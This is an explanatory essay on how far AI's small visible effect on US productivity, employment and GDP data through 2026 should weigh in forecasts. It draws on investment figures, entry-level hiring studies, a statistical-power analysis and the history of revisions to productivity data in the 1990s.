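# How much weight should the absence of visible impact so far carry in AI forecasts?

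## What is the argument from small effects so far?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been in wide public use since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but four years later its effects on national economies remain hard to find in official statistics. Many economists, investors and journalists conclude that AI will change little in the future, or only slowly. Others forecast large effects later, because electricity and computers were also slow to show up in the figures. Visible impact here means an effect large enough to stand out from ordinary variation in published data, measured across a whole economy unless a narrower setting is named.

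### The economic terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a call centre's staff settle six customer queries for every hour they work, the centre's labour productivity is six queries per hour. For a country, statisticians divide the value of everything people produced, corrected for inflation, by the total hours they worked.

Now suppose the centre buys faster computers and each person settles seven queries an hour. Labour productivity has gone up, but some of the gain came from extra equipment. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain, such as the gain from a better way of routing calls. Economists calculate it by subtraction, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, repeat an old description of it as a "measure of our ignorance".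 The two measures can grow at different rates. Over the four quarters to early 2026, US labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent, while TFP, adjusted for how hard firms were running their staff and machines, grew by 0.07 percent, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. People who say productivity is up and people who say nothing is happening may therefore both have read the figures correctly.

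A general-purpose technology is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in many industries. The steam engine was first used to pump water out of coal mines, and later led to railways, steamships and eventually standard time, which the railways needed for their timetables. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote in August 2026 that AI is plausibly the newest general-purpose technology. According to Syverson, earlier ones raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Transformative AI is a far stronger concept. It means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.

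### The inference in steps

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, supplied a clear specimen in February 2026. After three years with ChatGPT, Slok saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation, and concluded that AI would probably assist labour in some sectors rather than replace it in all of them, as Ma (2026) reported in *AI is everywhere except in the data*. Written out in full, the reasoning has four steps:

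1. AI has been in wide use for some years.
2. Its effects barely show in the data for the whole economy.
3. If AI were going to have large effects soon, they would have begun to show by now.
4. So its later effects will be small, or a long way off.

People usually leave step 3 unstated, though the argument depends mostly on it. Slok seems to have recognised the difficulty, because he added in the same note that there might be a "J-curve effect", and then "Maybe not". In a productivity J-curve, measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it, because statisticians do not count early spending on reorganisation as investment.

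The other premises can be disputed too. That same month, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said in the Financial Times that the AI take-off was "finally visible" (Fortune, 2026), which contradicts step 2. "Wide use" can also involve only a small share of working time. In late 2025, around 41 percent of American workers were using generative AI at work, but only about 6 percent of working hours involved it.

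Brynjolfsson and two co-authors had already tested a claim close to step 3. They averaged US productivity growth since 1948 over ten-year periods and checked whether growth in one period predicted growth in the next. It hardly did. An extra percentage point of annual labour productivity growth in one decade went with less than a tenth of a point extra in the next, and the earlier decade accounted for under 1 percent of the variation in the later one (an R² of 0.009). But the postwar record holds only six or seven separate decades, so the fifty observations overlap heavily, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a carry-over of four tenths of a point. The test also covers productivity growth from all causes, while step 3 concerns the contribution of a single technology. Still, the record gives little support for either extending a slow decade into the next one or taking it as the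 sign of a fast one.

### From capability to aggregate data

Step 3 also leaves out the stages between a capable machine and a national statistic. In the call centre example, software has the capability to understand a caller and answer a question about a bill. Adoption requires the company to buy the software, connect it to the billing records, satisfy its lawyers and start using it with real customers. Adoption doesn't automatically have an effect within the firm. If the software takes half the calls and the staff merely wait longer for the next one, output per hour worked doesn't change. It rises only when the company gives them other work or employs fewer of them.

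Finally, a change that eliminated most of the jobs in an entire industry could be barely perceptible in national productivity figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked through the case of American call centres, which employed about 2.2 million people in 2015. If AI cut that number by 60 percent with no loss of service, US labour productivity would rise by about 1 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, which averaged around 2 percent.

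In February 2026 The Economist, in *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, described much the same chain as three quantities: how many people use AI, how intensively they use it, and how much it improves each task. Their product is a rough estimate of the gain, on the further condition that firms reorganise their production around AI. Because the quantities multiply, a low value for any one of them holds down the total, so a flat national series doesn't show what is holding the gain down. A company that hasn't yet connected good software to its billing records and a company whose software gives wrong answers both contribute nothing to GDP growth, though their prospects are quite different.

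### Three conclusions

The wording of step 4 is deliberately loose because people who reason this way reach at least three different conclusions, sometimes within one article.

One conclusion drawn from small effects so far is that AI will never matter much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this possibility "false hopes" and grant that it has some historical support, since nuclear power never became too cheap to meter and fusion energy had been twenty years away for sixty years. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey comes close to this view. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) wrote, "So far, the economy has not played along," and added that the United States would be fortunate if AI matched even the short productivity boom of the late 1990s. But Frey's forecast rests mainly on a bottleneck that AI is supposed to create and that earlier digital tools largely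 avoided, so it would still stand if the inference from flat data were wrong.

Another conclusion is that AI will matter, but slowly. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reviewed nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls, and their findings agreed with the official data. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as fitting a century-old pattern of slow productivity gains.

The remaining one is that very large effects are not near. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* is an essay in this vein. Its authors think AI can change habits and raise productivity as the internet did, and they do not rule out runaway growth, but they see many hurdles in front of it. (They apply the word "transformative" to the internet as well, a much lower bar than the Industrial Revolution.)

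These are separate claims. One can doubt that transformative AI is close and still expect AI to do for productivity what electricity did. Four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effects on aggregate productivity "appear to be small so far", but still judged large and persistent effects likely. People often miss these distinctions in public debate. The investor Nilesh Jasani complained in Asia Times in 2026 that people use careful findings of "limited effects so far" to argue that there is time to adjust. That is a claim about timing, and a study of the past few years doesn't establish it without something like step 3.

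### The same observation in 2018, 2024 and 2026

In 2018 the business news site Quartz noted a "suspicious absence" of the productivity gains and job losses that many economists had expected from AI. It was reporting on *AI and the Economy*, in which Furman and Seamans (2018) wrote that AI had so far been "too small a component of the overall economy" to move labour markets much. In July 2024 The Economist, in *A sequence of zeroes*, found "little sign AI is having much of an effect on anything" beyond America's west coast. Slok's note followed in February 2026, and in October 2026 Slok again wrote that there were no signs of AI boosting productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026).

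These reports should lower confidence in forecasts of a boom much less than a run of separate failed tests would, partly because different articles often draw on the same numbers. The Economist in February 2026, Frey in May and CSIS in the middle of the year all cited the same body of adjusted productivity data from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

Another year without a visible effect also adds less evidence than one might expect, because each year's result largely contains the last. Suppose a large effect is coming and is equally likely to first become visible in any of the twenty years after a technology's release. The chance of seeing nothing in the first three years is then 17 in 20, or 85 percent, and the chance of seeing nothing in the first four is 80 percent. Someone who treated the third-year and fourth-year reports as independent would multiply the two and get 68 percent,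 which makes the absence of an effect look more surprising than it is. The right figure is 80 percent, since four years without a visible effect already include the first three. The fourth year rules out only the possibility that the effect would first appear that year.

The AI being assessed also kept changing. The AI that Furman and Seamans described in 2018 recognised images, played Go and poker, and answered simple requests through Alexa and Siri. In 2024 the examples were customer-service chatbots and a McDonald's drive-through trial in which the system added $222 worth of chicken nuggets to a bill. By 2026 The Economist was describing models that complete complex, hours-long tasks with little supervision, and Carollo and colleagues cited the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, as a case of AI speeding up research. The small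 economic effect of image classifiers is poor evidence about the effects of these newer models.

But if a better model has always just come out, that reply can be used to dismiss any disappointing record. Some of the old evidence still applies, because the small effects seen in 2018 and 2024 partly reflect how fast companies buy and connect new software and reorganise around it, and those habits change more slowly than the software does.

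### The opposite error

Some writers draw the opposite inference and treat small effects as a promising sign. *Productivity paradox* (Pethokoukis, 2025) says that "AI chatbots' (so far) negligible economic impact" ought to "encourage rather than alarm" technology optimists, because great technologies have historically gone through such a phase before their booms. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, October 2026) treats AI's absence from the GDP data as an opening for investors, saying that the boom will appear there once companies stop cutting costs and start building.

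A study of 25,000 Danish workers had encouraged Pethokoukis, and its two versions show how easily one result can fit different forecasts. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used differences between employers' chatbot policies and found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, ruling out effects larger than 1 percent. It presented this as a challenge to "narratives of imminent labor market transformation". A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, again reports null effects but concludes that technology reshapes work "well before it surfaces in earnings or hours". The null result alone would not justify this new emphasis, but the paper's evidence of reorganised tasks and of workers moving into better-paid occupations supports it.

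The optimists' version overlooks technologies that failed. Electricity had little effect at first and a large one later, but plenty of other inventions that started the same way never had much effect. Optimists would also have welcomed a productivity surge in 2025 as confirmation. If a surge would have raised the probability of a boom, its absence has to lower that probability, if only slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the mistake of counting slow growth as evidence for a boom. They say only that slow growth does not rule out faster growth later, and then argue separately for optimism from what particular technologies could do, such as the call-centre software and self-driving vehicles.

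Pessimists and optimists should both compare how probable the observation is if a conclusion is true with how probable it is if the conclusion is false. Only the ratio of the two, the likelihood ratio, should move a forecast, and it differs for the three conclusions. Flat figures after four years barely help to choose between the claim that AI will never matter much and the view that it is an ordinary general-purpose technology with a long delay, because we would expect flat figures in either case. They give more support to the claim that AI will matter slowly over a rival view that the gains arrive within a few years, since flat figures would be somewhat surprising on that view, and more so as the years pass. For the claim that very large effects are not near, the strength of the evidence depends on whether moderate effects would come first. If they would, today's flat figures are strong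 evidence against transformative AI in the next year or two. If AI's effects could go from barely visible to overwhelming without a long stage in between, the same figures are hardly evidence either way.

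## What has AI visibly changed by late 2026?

The argument's second step, that AI's effects barely show in economy-wide data, was fair in 2024. By late 2026 it is true of some statistics but badly wrong about others, most of all the money companies spend on building AI. It is closest to the truth for employment and productivity, which depend on what people gain or lose by using AI.

### Investment and prices

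American companies spend about $840 billion a year, roughly 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). That already exceeds spending in the telecoms and fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, and it is still speeding up. In the third quarter of 2026, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

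Consumer electronics, which normally get cheaper, have also become more expensive. Prices in one official category, which covers video, audio, photographic and information-processing equipment, fell by about 3 percent a year for three years and then rose by nearly 8 percent in the twelve months to March 2026, according to the Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues, as summarised by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). Demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips, storage devices and circuit boards, and some software companies may be passing on the cost of new AI features. By the third quarter, prices for computers and related equipment were rising at an annual rate of 13.1 percent (Baker, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, 2026). Carollo and colleagues think the price effects have been large enough to raise headline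 inflation. So at least one effect of AI on the whole economy is visible, though enthusiasts promised that costs would fall.

The effect on GDP is much smaller than the spending. GDP counts only what a country produces, so a server that an American company buys from Taiwan is added as investment but then subtracted as an import. Furman simulated the buildout with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. Spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that. In the simulation, the buildout left GDP only about 0.3 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and unemployment about 0.1 percentage point lower. The stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, roughly doubled the effect on GDP, to 0.6 percent.

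These results depend on the import share. Furman assumes 75 percent, while the Federal Reserve staff put it at about half, according to 金融界. If the share is half, the domestic part of the extra spending would be about 0.65 percent of GDP instead of a little over 0.3 percent, which is still modest. Some of the extra spending also displaces other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

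None of this measures whether AI is useful. Companies would buy the same chips and build the same data centers even if their hopes for AI later proved wrong, and Furman deliberately leaves any productivity gain out of the simulation.

### Software and research

Sales are better evidence than construction, because customers pay for something that already exists. Carollo and colleagues found that the firms that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output. Programmers were early and heavy users of AI. They produce more code with it, but how much more finished software results is disputed.

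Official data show a possible trace of this in one part of the economy. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), a St. Louis Fed blog post, reports that since generative AI arrived, labour productivity in this sector, which includes software publishing, telecoms, film and data processing, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy overall. The post's published title ends with a question mark, and that caution is sensible. A sector's output per hour can also rise because its companies sell more of an existing service without hiring anyone, and the timing alone doesn't show whether the growth came from that or from AI.

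AI has visibly changed mathematics by settling questions that had been open for decades, including the Navier–Stokes problem. Security researchers use AI models to find serious flaws in widely used software. Carollo and colleagues also mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the coding tools that speed up AI research itself. Little of this could appear in GDP yet, because a proof has no market price and repairing a software flaw before an attack produces no sale. Any economic gains will come through later products, and so far companies make relatively little use of AI in their own research and development.

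### Use by firms and workers

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 chief executives, chief financial officers and senior finance managers. Teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia asked them identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of businesses reported using AI, according to a summary in the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

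The US Census Bureau's survey gives a far lower figure for almost the same date. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and Census figures reported in December 2026 put the share at a quarter. The surveys differ in their wording, samples and weighting of firms. The weighting probably matters a good deal, because large companies are more likely to use AI and most companies are small. If a bank with 50,000 staff uses AI and nine corner shops do not, 10 percent of the firms use it, but nearly all the employees work for a firm that does.

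Describing a worker or company as using AI reveals little about how much they use it. In surveys from early 2026, over 40 percent of American workers used AI at work, but only about 10 percent used it every day. The polling company Gallup found in the third quarter that 53 percent of employees used it at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily. Gallup's questions differ from those in the earlier surveys, so the gap between 10 and 16 percent doesn't measure growth. Companies tend to apply AI in a few departments, such as IT, marketing or finance, and leave the rest of the organisation unchanged.

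*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American firms, found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. Executives reported gains in productivity and expected larger ones, especially in finance and high-skill services, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. A manager may notice that a report now takes an afternoon instead of two days, while the firm's sales per employee haven't changed. The manager could be seeing the gain early or overestimating it. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) documents that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but they too could be seeing gains early or overestimating them.

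### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI has affected employment concerns people aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which processes pay for more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Software development and customer service are typical of the occupations where a model could do the most.

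Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed groups therefore ended up with about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes mostly from firms hiring fewer beginners, and few of the young people already in these jobs have lost them.

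The study's first version, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 percent, and a later one reported 16 percent. The newest figure, 19 percent, is not directly comparable with these. The earlier figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, while the 19 percent comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by four points, not six, in eleven months.

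The switch to better occupation data also made the firm-adjusted estimates depend more on the details of the model, although they still point the same way, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledged in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision. The firm adjustment was a useful safeguard because, without it, exposed jobs might look bad merely because they are common in firms that have stopped hiring for other reasons.

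The researchers list several more grounds for doubt. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also begun to diverge in some respects before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Higher interest rates, which hit technology companies hard, were an obvious alternative explanation, but the researchers argued against it in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Their point about timing is good, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment is flat or rising where people use AI mainly as an assistant. Interest rates wouldn't produce that pattern. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has established how large a part.

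Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. This is compatible with the payroll study, because when a graduate can't get a programming job and takes one in a hotel, employment in the exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is not higher.

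The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, both versions of which reported null effects on earnings and hours, also conflicts with the American result less than it first appears to. It covered people already in work, at an earlier stage of adoption, whereas the American gap concerns people whom firms did not hire. Still, if AI were already making many workers redundant, the Danish data on hours should show some sign of it. The lack of any such sign limits how far the result for young Americans can be generalised.

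### Employment as a whole

In the ADP sample, total employment rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore report no widespread displacement. Researchers at Brookings and Yale's Budget Lab had already reached the same conclusion in a different way.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* compared changes in the mix of American occupations during the first 33 months of ChatGPT, to about August 2025, with changes during similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady. The researchers said their method would detect widespread disruption but might miss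 smaller effects. A fall in hiring among 22-to-25-year-olds in some occupations could be small enough for it to miss.

A later review, Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. "Premature" seems a little strong for the entry-level gap, which has persisted through a year of new data, but it is fair for the claim that AI caused all of it. Firms in a New York Fed survey reported that when AI affects a job, they retrain people more often than they lay them off, according to 金融界's account of the staff paper. This may be one reason total employment has held up.

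### The productivity pickup

US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since the third quarter of 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output rose while hours worked did not. GDP growth was also strong, first estimated at 3.4 percent and later revised to 4.3 percent.

One quarter is a poor guide, however. Quartz (2026) reported that productivity had grown at a rate of just 0.3 percent in the first quarter. Statisticians also keep revising the figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics originally estimated 3.6 percent for the third quarter. In March 2026 it put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 percent, but by December it was calling 4.9 percent the highest rate in six years, so it must have revised the 2025 figure down. Growth over a full year is steadier, at 2.4 percent to the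 third quarter of 2026 and roughly 2.5 percent to early 2026.

Economists disagree about whether AI accounts for any of this. Erik Brynjolfsson thinks it does. In an August interview with the Washington Post, which Slashdot excerpted in *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he called growth above 2 percent the best sustained stretch since the late-1990s boom. He argued that gains from a new technology arrive years after the investment, and that "they're starting to show up". Furman thinks a small gain from AI has begun, but that the evidence for it is still disputable.

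Carollo and colleagues doubt that AI explains the rise in productivity growth, mainly because most of the rise came before the current AI tools. Officially measured productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year in the weak period between 2007 and 2019. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, and it is close to the average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947.

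Frey has a different objection, which is that when demand is strong, companies run their people and machines harder, so output per hour rises without any improvement in technology. He noted that on a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that tries to remove this effect, labour productivity grew by only 0.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025. The AI boom could itself be adding to demand, through spending on data centres and by newly rich shareholders, and so raising measured productivity for a while without making anyone better at their job.

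Average productivity can also rise because less productive workers leave, even if nobody who remains works any better. The Economist pointed out that tighter immigration policy has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, and that temporary employment has fallen sharply. After the December figures, Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics also pointed to heavy investment in equipment and research, and to workers who have stayed in their jobs long enough to get good at them, in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026).

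Federal Reserve staff published their paper in November 2026 but completed most of the analysis in June, before the third-quarter jump. The annual growth rate has hardly changed since then, so the early cutoff isn't a serious weakness. The paper's argument from timing does have a gap. Whatever lifted productivity in 2020 or 2021 may no longer be lifting it in 2026, and AI could now account for part of the growth without any visible break in the series. Brynjolfsson could therefore be right, but a growth rate of 2.4 percent isn't evidence that he is, because several other causes would produce the same number. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, noted in a February speech, published by the bank as *The AI Moment?*, that most studies of the whole economy had found limited evidence of a significant AI effect.

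Labour's share of output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect this if AI were replacing workers, but also if output per hour were rising faster than pay for any other reason.

### What is missing

By December 2026, nobody had shown that AI had raised economy-wide productivity growth or reduced total employment. The mix of occupations had not changed unusually fast either, at least up to the summer of 2025. These are the absences that step 2 can properly refer to, and nearly all the evidence for them is American.

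Building AI has visibly affected investment, imports and some prices. Productivity in the information sector and the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI have also visibly changed, but how much of that is due to AI remains uncertain. Economists can't separate AI's effect on overall productivity from other influences. Annual productivity growth of 2.4 percent could include a few tenths of a percentage point from AI, or nothing.

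## Would official statistics show a large effect in the making?

Failing to see an effect is evidence against it only if the data would have shown it. Statistical power is the chance that a test or data series would reveal an effect of a given size if it existed. If a bathroom scale's readings vary by 1.5 kg from day to day, it will soon show a loss of 10 kg, but confirming a loss of 0.5 kg could take weeks of readings. To judge the power of the productivity figures, we need to know roughly how large AI's effect should be now and how much productivity growth varies for other reasons.

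### The effect to expect from present use

Current AI use should be adding at most a few tenths of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, according to a calculation by The Economist in February 2026. The share of American working hours that involved generative AI had risen from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025, and a review of studies in real workplaces put the average productivity gain from using it at 15 to 30 percent. Multiplying the extra 1.6 percent of hours by that gain gives roughly 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth over the year. Only the increase in hours counts towards growth, because the hours people were already spending with AI had raised the level of productivity earlier.

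The figures for hours come from a regular survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, and its later results point to a smaller effect. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share had reached only 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026, up 0.6 points from a year earlier. The Economist's method would turn that increase into 0.1 to 0.2 points of growth. The survey also asks people how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. By their own estimates, workers saved 1.6 percent of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent by the second quarter of 2026, an increase of about a third of a point a year.

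All these figures assume that people use all the time they save productively, which is why The Economist called its own estimate "almost certainly too generous". Workers may instead keep some of that time for themselves. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), by the economists who run the survey, calls this on-the-job leisure, which makes workers better off but adds nothing to output. It was probably common at first, because only 5.4 percent of firms had formally adopted generative AI in February 2024, and managers who don't know about the saved hours can't reassign them. Some workers also use AI to produce poor work that a colleague then has to check or redo.

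Jason Furman's estimate suggests that much of the time AI saves workers does not raise measured productivity. He told the Chinese business news service Yicai in July 2026 that AI had probably added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. If workers now save 2.2 percent of their hours, less than a quarter of that saving has turned into measured output. Both numbers are rough, so the fraction is even less certain.

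The calculation could also be too low. It counts only time saved on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and discoveries, and a survey about working hours may not fully capture the work of an AI agent that runs overnight. The results also depend heavily on the inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 to forecast AI's effect on TFP and reached very different conclusions. Still, several inputs would have to be far off to raise the estimate from a few tenths of a point to several points.

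### How noisy productivity growth is

US labour productivity grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, according to official figures in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. The standard deviation of annual growth, which measures how far a typical year differs from the average, was 1.45 percentage points. Productivity rose by 5.5 percent in 2020 and fell by 1.6 percent in 2022, both for reasons unrelated to generative AI.

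Averaging over several years reduces this noise. The standard error of an average over *n* years (the typical distance between the observed average and the true one) is 1.45 divided by the square root of *n*. By a common convention, researchers take an effect seriously once it is at least two standard errors from zero, which requires (2 × 1.45 / effect)² years of data. That is about 34 years for an effect of half a point and about one year for an effect of 3 points.

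| AI's addition to annual productivity growth | Years until the expected gap equals two standard errors | Chance of seeing a gap that large after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 135 | 5% |
| 0.5 points | 34 | 10% |
| 1 point | 8 | 27% |
| 1.5 points | 4 | 53% |
| 3 points | 1 | 98% |

The last column shows the statistical power of four years of data. If AI had no effect, luck alone would produce a gap large enough to count as a detection about 2 percent of the time. Even after the 34 years listed in the middle column, the chance of detecting a half-point effect is only about even. Economists would have to wait nearly 70 years for an 80 percent chance.

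The rows for 1 and 1.5 points mark the ends of the range Syverson gave for earlier general-purpose technologies at their height. So even if AI had matched electricity's peak effect from the day ChatGPT came out, there would have been between a one-in-four and an even chance of seeing it in four years of national data.

Productivity grew by 2.1 percent in 2023, 2.9 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*. The average is 2.4 percent, about 0.4 points above the long-run rate, but the standard error over three years is more than 0.8 points. The figures are therefore compatible with AI having added nothing to growth, or as much as a full point.

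This calculation treats the years as independent, but a strong year sometimes comes at the expense of a later one, as may have happened with 2020 and 2022. When such swings cancel out, long averages are steadier than the formula implies. The pandemic years also add noise. If the series ends in 2019, the standard deviation falls to 1.27 points and the time needed to detect a half-point effect falls to 26 years.

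More seriously, the formula treats the growth rate without AI as known. Recent growth is 0.9 percentage points above the 2007 to 2019 rate of 1.5 percent a year, but only 0.2 points above the average since 1947. The choice of baseline therefore changes the apparent gain by more than the whole effect one would expect from present use of AI. The formula also assumes that the effect arrives at full strength in the first year, whereas people have taken up AI gradually.

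A few years of ordinary productivity growth are good evidence against a very large current effect but almost no evidence against a small one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios at both ends of this range. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, and economists probably couldn't detect the effect in that year's national figures. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15 percent a year and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, which would be obvious without a statistical test.

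Industry data can be better than economy-wide data at detecting an effect, because AI use is concentrated. In the St. Louis Fed's survey, people in information services used generative AI for 14 percent of their working hours, the most of any industry, while those in leisure, accommodation and other services used it for 2.3 percent. If AI is raising productivity, the information sector is a sensible place to look first, and the St. Louis Fed reported in October 2026 that growth there has been unusually fast. But information workers reported saving only 2.6 percent of their time in late 2024, compared with an average of 1.4 percent. Savings of that size would make the sector grow only slightly faster than the rest of the economy. If its lead is much larger, either AI is raising productivity more than the reported savings suggest or something else is also contributing.

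### Revised figures and the revival of the 1990s

Revisions make the official figures even harder to interpret. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8 percent. By May, Frey was quoting 1.8 percent for the same quarter. A one-point revision to one quarter's annualised rate changes full-year growth by about a quarter of a point, which may be as much as AI is contributing.

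Revisions to official statistics can change people's minds quickly. The economist Alex Imas had written that the gains seen in studies of individual tasks were not yet showing in national data. He changed that view in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026, after new figures with a large upward revision seemed to show AI's effects. However, the revision did not show what caused the growth.

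Economists now date the revival in American productivity growth to about 1995, but the official statistics didn't show it for years. The estimate of growth in 1996 was 0.7 percent at first, 1.3 percent a year later, and 2.5 percent by January 1999. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) compared the figures available each January with what forecasters believed. They concluded that the data available through 1998 had shown no sign of an acceleration.

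Forecasters therefore did not see the productivity revival at first. In early 1995, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, expected long-run productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year. In early 1997, when the revival was already under way, it expected 1.2 percent. Its forecast reached 1.8 percent in 1999, 2.3 percent in 2000 and 2.7 percent in 2001. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers raised its forecast even later, from 1.3 percent in 1999 to 2.0 percent in 2000, after statisticians had changed how they measured output and raised their estimates of past growth.

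By 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted the official figures showing weak productivity growth. Companies were reporting healthy profits while prices rose slowly, which is hard to explain if workers are producing hardly any more per hour. He was using other data to check a series that had too little statistical power to reveal a change in growth by itself.

Better data would have helped the other forecasters, but only partly. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduced the forecasts closely. Each year, a forecaster following the rule takes the difference between the latest growth figure and their previous estimate of the trend, and moves the estimate by 11.5 percent of that difference:

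new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

Suppose the forecaster believes trend growth is 1.5 percent, and growth then rises permanently to 2.5 percent. After one year the forecaster's estimate is 1.615 percent, and it takes nearly six years to reach 2 percent. If AI had permanently raised growth by half a percentage point four years ago, someone following this rule would by now have raised their estimate by about 0.2 points.

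This slow adjustment is defensible. Edge and colleagues point out that the year-to-year noise in productivity growth is about as large as the shifts of the early 1970s and mid-1990s, so a forecaster who adjusted faster would mostly have been reacting to noise. When they doubled the size of the adjustment, the estimates became more volatile than the real forecasts, falling to 0.8 percent in 1997 and reaching 3.2 percent in 2004. The standard rule also fitted the productivity slowdown of the 1970s reasonably well. The Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8 percent in 1970 and didn't lower its estimate to 1.5 percent until 1979. Forecasters can therefore be late to recognize a slowdown as well as a speedup, so a change they haven't noticed isn't necessarily good news.

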